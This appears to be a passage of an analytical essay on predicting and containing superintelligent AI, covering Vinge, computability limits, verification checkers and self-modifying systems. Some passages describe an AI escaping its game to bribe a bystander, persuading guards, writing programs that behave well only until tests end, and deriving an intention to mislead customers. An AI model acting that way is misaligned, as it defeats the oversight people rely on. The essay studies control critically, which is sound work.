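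If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, your chances of winning are also worse than you thought, because its search has probably found something good that you missed. The same move from RandomBlue improves your chances, because RandomBlue chose it at random and it is probably bad.

One comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* fairly objects that unpredictable moves with a predictable result don't show that a player is intelligent. Someone facing an opponent that moves at random can't predict its moves either, but can be confident of winning. An intelligent player differs from a random one because its surprising moves tend to help it.

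A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* argues that Yudkowsky's examples aren't mysterious. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature as long as the heating works. You can't predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat adjusts the heating as these conditions change. Kasparov's wins are predictable because he similarly adapts his moves to his opponent's, though his methods are much harder to understand.

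According to AI Impacts, a research group, nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond about twelve bounces, even though it will end up in the hole at the bottom. But the ball isn't aiming for the hole. If somebody covered the hole, the ball would come to rest somewhere else, whereas a thermostat in a colder room runs the heating for longer to reach the set temperature.

The thermostat also weakens the link between intelligence and unpredictability, because it shows that this kind of forecast doesn't require great intelligence in the system. The forecast needs a system that steers towards a known target and is good enough to reach it. Great intelligence can make a system good enough, but a thermostat can do the job with a strip of metal that bends when it gets warm.

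### Knowing the goal

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure that they will arrive. He would be just as sure if the friend lived on the other side of the city and took a completely different route. He is sure because he believes that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets.

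The forecast depends on the first belief, that the friend wants him to catch the flight, because skill and knowledge of the streets would help the friend reach any destination. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the same skill and knowledge would make him almost certain to miss it. Likewise, if somebody had bribed the world champion to lose, the 800-point lead would give no reason to expect a win, and the champion would be skilful enough to make the loss look genuine. Greater ability makes a result more certain only for an observer who knows which result the system is aiming for.

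Deep Blue's programmers wrote the procedure by which it searched through possible moves and preferred positions that were better for it. They could infer from this design that it would try to win, although they could not foresee how. The designers of a language model cannot infer its goal in this way, because training sets its weights and nobody writes the goal into them. They can observe what the model has aimed for in the past, but this is only evidence about its goal, which might lead to different behaviour in circumstances they have not tested.

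Knowing the rules of chess helps a forecaster as much as knowing the program's goal. A chess program can't win by moving a rook diagonally, and its rating comes from many games under the same rules. Yudkowsky's idea of cognitive uncontainability describes what happens when an observer has no list of legal moves. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, or say precisely what it can and cannot do. To a novice, the best chess programs are uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows the program won't reach out and knock the board over.

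But that knowledge might fail for a more capable system. Yudkowsky points out that every computer is part of the real world, which is much more complicated than any game the computer plays. He imagines a tic-tac-toe player that makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a proof about a game, such as the proof that perfect play always leads to a draw, covers only the moves that the game allows.

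In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century family that wants to cool its home. The family might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But if a visitor from the future showed them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they do not know the physics. If they had good reason to believe that the visitor was very able and wanted to cool the house, they could still make the Vingean forecast that the house would become cool.

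They could not foresee what else the machine would do. It might be noisy, or blow hot air into the neighbour's window. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and asserts that the great majority are unsafe or have harmful side effects. He gives no proof about the proportion, and a system that took side effects into account would not choose its path at random. But his point shows a weakness in the airport example. The passenger expects the friend to stop at red lights as well as reach the airport, and that expectation comes from knowing much more about the friend than where they are driving. The score in chess covers everything that matters, but in most other work, a forecast that the system will achieve its stated goal leaves out much of what people care about.

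Designers can predict some things about a system without knowing its goal. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, because a great many goals require energy. Yampolskiy writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on such intermediate goals. If he is right, designers could predict that a superintelligence would try to acquire resources, but that prediction would not make the system any easier to rely on.

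Designers who are surprised by a machine can't conclude that it is more capable than they are. Yudkowsky notes that a program can surprise people while being less competent than they are, if it searches among options that people rarely consider. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description.

### Forecasts about a superintelligence

Vinge once made a much broader claim than the principle that bears his name. In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished replies that several scientists and writers made in 1998. Two of them, Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, argued that people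 could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence.

Bostrom's boldest forecast was that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in every direction, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if there were several independent, competing agents, we could use the theory of economic rationality to predict some of their behaviour. His main argument was that the people who build the first superintelligence will be able to influence what it values, and its advanced technology will let it shape the world accordingly, so predicting the distant future requires working out what those people will value. Bostrom thought that only a fairly small number of values were plausible, and that the world would probably settle into the state that one of them favours.

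Like the airport forecast, this prediction depends on knowing the goal. It works if the builders give the machine the values they intend. If they make a mistake, the machine will still bring about what it values, but a forecaster who studied the builders will have predicted the wrong future. Bostrom's list of plausible values consists of things people might want, and a faulty training procedure may produce none of them.

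Nielsen made a more modest argument that does not depend on goals. He read Vinge's "unknowable" as "unpredictable" and thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions. He wrote that forecasts might become much less reliable, but people could still use the laws of physics, for example, to rule out some possibilities, such as faster-than-light signals. According to relativity, anyone who could send such signals could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever send them, however clever it is.

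How much this approach excludes depends on how well people understand the domain. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes an example from chemistry, where the laws are so well established that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is far less well understood. Confidence tricks have often worked in ways their victims had never imagined, and nobody has a list of all the arguments that could persuade a guard to open a door. Designers can therefore learn much more from Nielsen's method about what a superintelligence could do in chemistry than about what it could persuade people to do.

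In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) answered his critics with the narrower claim that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, which left the nature of the later world quite open. He said that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He thought the most likely outcome was a very rapid rise of superintelligence from networks of many small devices, and the next most likely was that superintelligence would never arise because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software. He called such betting "really foolish", but he would have had no reason to rank the possibilities if he believed that the future was completely unknowable.

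### Are people unpredictable because they are intelligent?

The dilemma's first horn compares a superintelligent machine to a human. People are hard to predict, but much of the difficulty has little to do with their intelligence.

Much of a system's unpredictability comes from the observer's ignorance. A waiter can't predict what a stranger will order but often knows what a regular will have, though the regular is no less intelligent. Some of it comes from noise, such as the small tremors that prevent a darts player from hitting the same spot twice. Skill reduces this kind of unpredictability, so a champion's darts land much closer together than a beginner's.

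Many people would add free will. Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, suggests that observers are too quick to do so. People see no freedom in a reflex, where an animal responds to a stimulus simply and predictably, but they tend to imagine some underlying freedom when behaviour is more complex. They do this because they find it implausible that a system following definite rules could be unpredictable. Rule 30 shows that such a system can be unpredictable, at least to an observer who has no shortcut. People's unpredictability is therefore weak evidence that they have free will, though this does not settle whether they do.

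Freedom also doesn't have to make people unpredictable. If an honest friend finds your wallet, you can be almost certain you will get it back, even though the friend is free to keep it. And if freedom did require choices that nothing determines, there would be no reason to think a brilliant person had more of it than anyone else.

Intelligence makes people unpredictable in the way Vinge noticed, by giving them ideas that would not have occurred to the observer. A machine more capable than its designers would presumably have such ideas too, but it need not share the other sources of human unpredictability to the same degree. Its designers can copy it, return it to an earlier state and give it the same problem a thousand times, which no employer can do with an employee. They can also remove the randomness from its choice of words. Researchers have to measure whether more capable AI models in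 fact behave more consistently.

The boss of a brilliant employee can't predict her next idea, but may be quite sure that she won't steal from the company. The boss bases this on her past conduct, her references and a lifetime's experience of other people. A superintelligence would have a record too, but its designers would have no experience of anything else like it.

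## What logic proves about machines that never make mistakes

Designers who have no experience of anything like a superintelligence might try to prove in advance that it will behave well. In the 1930s, the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found limits to such proofs when they showed that no mechanical procedure can settle every question about whole numbers or about computer programs. Turing was referring to theorems of this kind when he said in 1947 that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent. Several recent papers apply these theorems to AI.

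### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs for ever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and works out, in a finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. Turing proved that there is no such procedure.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a program that stops only when it finds one will run for a very long time, but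 nobody knows whether it will run for ever.

The usual proof starts by supposing that the procedure exists, and then builds a program that defeats it:

1. Suppose that a procedure H always answers correctly whether a program P halts on an input x.
2. A program is a piece of text, so one program can be the input of another. Write a program D that takes any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text.
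3. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "does not halt", D stops at once.
4. Now give D its own text as input. If H answers that D halts, D loops for ever. If H answers that D does not halt, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The diagonal cells show what each program does with its own text. D does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so it differs from every row in at least one place and can't be in the table, which contradicts the assumption that the table includes every program.

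### From halting to behaviour and proof

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything else a program does. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether a program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as the number of lines, which is easy to count. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X. A procedure that could always decide this could be used to solve the halting problem. If you remove any program's output instructions and add a line at the end that prints X, the new program prints X exactly if the old one halts.

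Gödel's incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for proving statements from them. For any such system that is strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved this statement, the statement would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, so the statement is true. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind, one that never proves a contradiction, cannot prove its own consistency.

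Mathematicians can add the missing statement as a new axiom, but the stronger system has another statement it can't prove. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes Turing's study of what happens when mathematicians repeat this step. Every true statement of a basic kind, including every truth of the form "this checkable property holds for all whole numbers", eventually becomes provable if somebody chooses each step well, but no mechanical rule can make all of those choices.

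Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat these theorems as settling Premise 1, both in their 2025 paper and in its journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. But a problem is undecidable if no single procedure solves every case, and most cases may still be easy. For example, the halting problem is undecidable, but we can easily tell that a program that counts down from ten will stop.

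### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

Turing's opponent objected that an infallible machine must sometimes fail to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this idea into a theorem about AI systems that may decline to answer. They define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. On every question it is either right or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
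- A group of people **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate. Their reasons can be proofs or tests, and the assumption can be false.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system can have at most two of these properties. In the proof, the system, A, must decide whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. In the simplest version, A is deterministic and always finishes. They write a program called Gödel_program, which runs A on Gödel_program's own text. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, it returns 0 and stops.

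If A answers "well-behaved", it is wrong because the program then loops, and if it answers "not well-behaved", it is wrong because the program then stops. An accurate A must therefore abstain. But a person who trusts A can reason that A will not answer "well-behaved", since that would be a mistake, so the program will stop. The person has proved in a couple of lines the answer to a question that A can never answer, so A fails the definition of human-level reasoning.

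The conflict disappears if any one of the three properties is missing. If nobody assumes that A is accurate, nobody has the proof, so A can abstain and still match people on this problem. If A makes mistakes, the proof depends on a false assumption. And if A doesn't have to match people on every problem, it can abstain on this one.

The full proof also covers systems that use chance or might never finish. Gödel_program can't run such a system and wait for its output, so it takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A's calculations about P. It checks the record step by step, which takes a finite time. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs P on this same input and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, P halts whenever the verdict is "well-behaved", so Gödel_program always halts too. But if A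 ever gave this verdict on Gödel_program itself, then Gödel_program, given the record of that run, would call itself on the same input endlessly, and the verdict would be false.

A similar theorem applies to real computers, which have limited time. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that stops only if A concludes that it will not stop within T steps. If A reached this conclusion much before step T, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore run for nearly T steps or abstain. Yet someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time.

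### Systems that are allowed to be wrong

Turing's remark covers only infallible machines, but Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem to some that make mistakes by requiring a form of calibration instead of accuracy. If a system answers "halts" in a proportion p of its runs on a program, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same goes for "does not halt". For an ordinary program that certainly halts, a system that ever answers "halts" must do so at least 75% of the time, and it may wrongly answer "does not halt" up to 25% of the time.

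The program that defeats such a system runs it repeatedly on the program's own text and compares the frequency of "halts" with the tosses of a fair coin. The program loops for ever if the comparison indicates that the system answers "halts" more than half the time, and stops if it indicates less than half. The comparison is wrong at most 1% of the time. A system that answers "halts" in 80% of runs is therefore badly calibrated, because the program halts at most 1% of the time. A system that answers "halts" in 20% of runs is too, because the program then halts at least 99% of the time. At exactly half, the comparison usually never ends, so the program doesn't either. The system can remain calibrated only by never answering "halts", even though the program then almost certainly halts.

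This is a much stricter requirement than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, though she can be wrong about any particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition has to hold for every program separately, so one program written to defeat the system is enough to violate the definition. That program would hardly affect ordinary calibration if it were one question among a million.

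### Where the human advantage comes from

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is just as demanding. A machine that proved every theorem known to mathematics and abstained only on Gödel_program would not qualify. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They defend the definition with an example from chess: if most players could easily solve certain positions that a machine struggled with, the machine would lack some part of human thinking. But a chess position doesn't depend on who is trying to solve it, whereas Gödel_program is hard for A only because it contains A, and a different system, B, could answer it correctly.

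The person in the proof also has no insight that A lacks. A could work out that Gödel_program halts if A is accurate, because this follows from the text of the program. The person concludes that the program halts only by assuming that A is accurate. If A made the same assumption and acted on it, it would answer "well-behaved", the program would loop, and the assumption would be false. If the person trusts A because it has passed a million tests, the "proof" that the program will halt is no more certain than those tests.

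The same construction works on a human. Suppose a program emails Alice, a logician who always replies within a day, and asks her whether the program will ever stop. If she replies "yes", it loops forever, and after any other reply it stops. If Alice never makes mistakes, she can reply neither "yes" nor "no", so she must give some other reply and the program will stop. Her colleague Bob, who trusts her never to make mistakes, can prove this, but that doesn't make him the better logician. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, also acknowledges that human reasoning has the same limit if it works like a finite formal system.

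Engineers could train a new version of A to recognise Gödel_program, or combine A with B. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the new version would have its own Gödel_program. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* makes the same point about a language model combined with a program that checks its answers, which would still have a limit, though a different one. That is correct, but somebody would have to write a new program for each combination, solely to defeat it.

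In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a much bolder conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that no machine can be equal to a human mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar view. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against Lucas, quotes his reasoning. He held that every machine is in essence a formal system, and that for each consistent system of the relevant kind there is a formula that it cannot prove but that "we can see to be true".

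But people can see that the formula is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians assume this about ordinary arithmetic, but they couldn't simply assume it about a system with billions of weights that nobody understands. People can't be certain that their own reasoning is consistent, either. If Lucas's mind worked by formal rules, there would be a corresponding formula about those rules that he could not prove, and he might never notice.

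Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from this argument. They claim only that people can solve a problem that an accurate system cannot if they assume that the system is accurate, not that people can outdo every possible AI system. They explicitly include the assumption that Lucas needed in their definition of trust. This protects the theorem from the usual objections to Lucas but makes the conclusion much weaker. The theorem gives little support to Premise 2, because a system that abstains on Gödel_program and gets everything else right would be extremely reliable.

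### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Rice's theorem applies to safety as well as to halting. This seems a more direct threat to Premise 3's critics, who think people could control a machine they can't predict. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The paper supposes that we have a perfectly precise definition of harm, then asks whether a procedure could always tell if a program acting on data about the world will harm people.

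Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to prove that no procedure can always recognise harmful programs. For any program T and input I, they construct a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people. HaltHarm reaches its harmful instruction if and only if T halts on I. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and conclude that nobody could contain it.

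This conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment, which requires the control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act in all other cases. A prison that never lets anyone out contains its prisoners in the ordinary sense, but it would fail by this definition if one of them were harmless.

The standard reply is that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, which designers do not have to accept. A checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would refuse HaltHarm, even when T never halts and HaltHarm would do no harm. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a related objection from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible makes a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

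Programmers have relied on cautious checkers for decades. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a computer. Many compilers reject a program that tries to add a number to a name, even if the faulty line would never run. They therefore reject some harmless programs, but they can guarantee that the programs they accept are free of this error. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, which accepts only programs that its checker can prove safe.

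Pérez-Acle also proves that any such checker must refuse some safe programs. For each checker, he constructs a program that looks for the checker's proof that the program itself is safe, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. A checker that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the program never finds a proof and never does anything forbidden, which makes it safe. The program is also short. In a test with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker.

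This program is as contrived as Gödel_program, but crude checkers also reject many ordinary safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of one very simple kind with three, four and five internal states. One checker rejected any machine containing the forbidden action, even if the machine would never reach it. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

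An alternative is to run a program for a while and approve it if nothing bad happens. Pérez-Acle tried this on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

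That is less comforting if a superintelligence writes the programs, because it could write one that behaves well until the test is over. This would not help it against a checker that requires a proof. If the checker works correctly and its definition of harm is right, the worst that could happen is that it rejects the program, however clever the program is.

The trade-off remains even when programs have a time limit. If a program may run for only an hour, a checker can always predict what it will do by running a copy in isolation for that hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about that long. He tested eight checkers, each against a program that consulted the checker and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Only the checker that ran its program for the full time allowed predicted it correctly.

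Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that people can formally verify only highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They thought verification would be useless for a superintelligence, which would need a general programming language and data about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That conclusion is a judgement about engineering, which their theorem does not establish.

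Melo and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose building AI systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, and requiring every calculation to halt. Standard neural networks meet the second condition because they perform a fixed number of operations on each input. Somebody could therefore check every possible input in principle, but this is impractical because an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter that examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter doesn't have to predict the system's behavior in general, but it needs a rule that correctly separates acceptable outputs from harmful ones, and they admit that writing this rule is the main difficulty.

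Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem may not apply to containment, because the theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's inputs and outputs. Two programs might give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, although he expects that it is undecidable. His objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which goes directly from halting to a harmful action without using Rice's theorem.

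### Systems that rewrite themselves

All these checkers examine a program that stays the same. A superintelligence might rewrite its own program, and a proof about the old version might not apply to the new one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that an algorithm can check a fixed system at one instant but cannot establish that the result will hold through all the system's changes.

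The first half of this claim holds for a particular system on finite hardware, because an algorithm can in principle search all its states. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which by his figure has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many for any computer to search. He also shows that no algorithm can certify safety for every possible finite configuration at once.

For the second half, he represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same, meaning that it is safe both before and after the change or unsafe both times. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, not to safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a system's lasting safety unless it has stopped changing what it computes, and he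 classes systems that have stopped as narrow AI.

The proof assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on what the old version computed, not on how its code was written, which would be strange for a system that edits its own code. Finally, it counts a program that never produces output as unsafe, though most people would consider it harmless. This last assumption is easy to change without losing the result.

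A more serious problem is that the conclusion is about a system already known to be safe, while the theorem also includes programs whose present safety is unknown. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule replaces each program with an unsafe version that answers at most one. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now can therefore predict that it will be unsafe after the change. The only thing no algorithm can decide in this example is whether the program was safe to begin with.

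Other rules do support the conclusion. Under one such rule, the next version runs the present one on the number 0 and does harm if that run halts. Even if we knew for certain that the present version was harmless, we would need to know whether it halts on 0 to predict whether the next version will be harmless. So Gumbau Mezquita is right that no algorithm can make this forecast for every program and every rule.

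Designers, however, can choose the rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply if they permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would reduce the system's ability to improve itself. They could also make it stop after each change and wait for a new check, which would take time. He adds that whether an actual system will ever become unsafe without its checker detecting it is an empirical question that can't be settled by a general theorem.

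A system can also stop rewriting itself without being narrow. It can still learn without changing its code, by storing what it reads and using it later. If we count everything it has read as part of its input, it computes the same function throughout, even if it learns chemistry one year and Portuguese the next.

### Errors and abstentions on ordinary programs

None of these theorems establishes how often a system must abstain. They are compatible with a system that abstains on one question in a trillion or on half the questions people ask. The halting problem is a good test of how much this matters, because many people need to know whether their programs will stop.

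*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,328 programs from a 2025 competition for software that checks other software. The models had to decide whether each program would stop on every input, as about two-thirds of them do. Under the competition's rules, a model earns two points for correctly answering that a program always stops. It earns one point if it correctly answers that a program can run for ever and gives a valid proof. "Unknown" earns nothing. A model loses 16 points for wrongly answering that a program can run for ever, and 32 for wrongly answering that it always stops.

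The two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, answered "unknown" less than 1% of the time. They scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Unlike Gödel_program, the test programs were not written to defeat these models. GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several sequences of instructions at once, and it made almost none on simple loops.

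Sultan and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, in which they took ten answers from the same model for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. For Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, this raised the share of "unknown" from 2% to 23%, but its competition score rose from 225 to 2,895 because it made far fewer heavily penalised mistakes. GPT-5 abstained on only 3% of programs, and its score would have put it second in the competition, behind a specialised program called PROTON.

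The models were much worse at proving their answers. When a model answered that a program could run for ever, it also had to describe an endless path through the program for separate software to check. When GPT-5 correctly gave this answer, only 41% of its descriptions passed, so requiring a valid proof would have meant rejecting more than half of these correct answers.

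## Is a deterministic machine limited to what its designers know?

The theorems of logic limit every machine, whoever designed it. According to Premise 4, a deterministic machine that its designers fully understand can do no more than they put into it, which would be a much lower limit. The idea is about a century older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

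People can know how to order a machine to compute a result without knowing the result. Anyone with a calculator can find the product of two ten-digit numbers, but hardly anyone knows it beforehand. So even if Lovelace's remark is true, a machine could still produce results its designers did not know.

### Turing's pupil

Turing answered Lovelace twice. In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he compared the view that a machine's intelligence only reflects its creator's to giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. He thought a teacher would be pleased that the lessons had worked, but would not claim the discoveries without having actually taught them to the pupil. The teacher would have foreseen in very broad outline what the pupil might do, but would not expect to foresee the details.

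Turing's second answer is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 article that introduced his test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but that this didn't prove such machines were impossible. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too.

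Turing also answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been hasty and careless in working out what to expect. He did not expect this to silence his critics, who could say that the surprise came from his own mind. His better point was that they assumed anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. A child can learn rule 30 in a few minutes without learning the colour of the billionth cell in its central column.

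Later in the article, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what happens inside it, but can still predict its behaviour to some extent. Such a machine is not strictly a counterexample to Premise 4, which covers only machines that their designers fully understand. A counterexample has to outdo its designers even though they fully understand it.

### Samuel's program and Samuel's reply

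Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by multiplying features of the position, such as each side's freedom to move, by numerical weights and adding the results. It then compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. Samuel chose the features and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but he did not know what the best weights were. In *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program.

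The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes a publicised match in 1962 in which the program won a single game against Robert Nealey, a win that later accounts exaggerated. Samuel was not a champion either, but Premise 4 compares a machine with its designers, so a machine that beats its own programmer is enough to cast doubt on the premise.

Wiener used the program as evidence in May 1960, and Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

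Samuel was denying that the machine had a will, but he never claimed that it played no better than he did. His slogan is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the programmer's instructions, but then it sets no limit on what a machine can achieve. In that sense, Euclid put every theorem of his geometry into his axioms, including those that nobody proved for another two thousand years. If "put in" covers only what the programmer knew, the slogan does set a limit, but Samuel's program exceeded it, because he did not know the weights. Premise 4 needs the second sense but seems plausible because of the first. Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that a computer can in a sense do only what people tell it to do, but that they can tell it to search for a solution they don't know.

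Samuel's idea of "subsidiary intentions" also partly supports Wiener. A program with instructions to earn its owner as much as possible, and rules for working out the means, might derive the intention to mislead customers. The owner never wanted that, although it follows from what the owner put in. Wiener was prepared to accept that people may eventually be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might need much longer to understand it than the machine needed to act. Samuel was not persuaded, and two decades later he called Wiener's preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981).

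### Three meanings of "tool"

In the dilemma, the limited machine is a "deterministic tool". People who call a machine a mere tool may mean that it is deterministic, that its designers fully understand it, or that it has no goals of its own. Simple tools such as hammers and pocket calculators often have all three properties, but more complicated machines can have some without the others.

| | Deterministic? | Fully understood? | Goals of its own? | What it does that its designers can't |
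|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine on fixed settings | Yes | The search is; a neural network that scores positions is not | No. It steers towards a win, which its designers chose | Beats every human player |
| Language model run deterministically | Yes | No | Disputed | Writes competently on more subjects than any one person knows |
| Proof checker | Yes | Very nearly | No | Checks millions of lines of proof without tiring |

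A chess engine needs fixed settings to be deterministic. Many engines search with several processors and stop after a set time, so small differences in timing can change the move. If the operator limits the engine to one processor and a fixed number of positions, it will choose the same move every time it is given the same position, and it will still beat the world champion.

There is also a general argument that determinism doesn't limit a machine's ability. Wherever a program uses a random number, its designers can instead use a number from a fixed formula whose output looks random. Turing noted in the 1950 article that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that makes its choices from the digits of pi looks much the same. A language model that gets its "random" numbers from such a formula, starting at the same point each time, is deterministic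 but writes as well as one that uses chance. So a deterministic machine can be as capable as one that uses chance, except at tasks that require numbers an opponent can't work out, such as choosing a password.

Whether a machine has goals is a separate question from whether it is deterministic or limited to what its designers know. A roulette wheel has no goals, yet it is neither deterministic in practice nor limited to what the casino knows. A chess engine has only the goal its designers chose, but a language model may have goals that nobody gave it.

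### Does full understanding set a ceiling?

The clearest counterexample to the remaining part of Premise 4, about full understanding, is a simple chess program. It lists every possible arrangement of a few pieces and marks as lost those in which the side to move is checkmated. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until no marks change. The remaining positions are draws.

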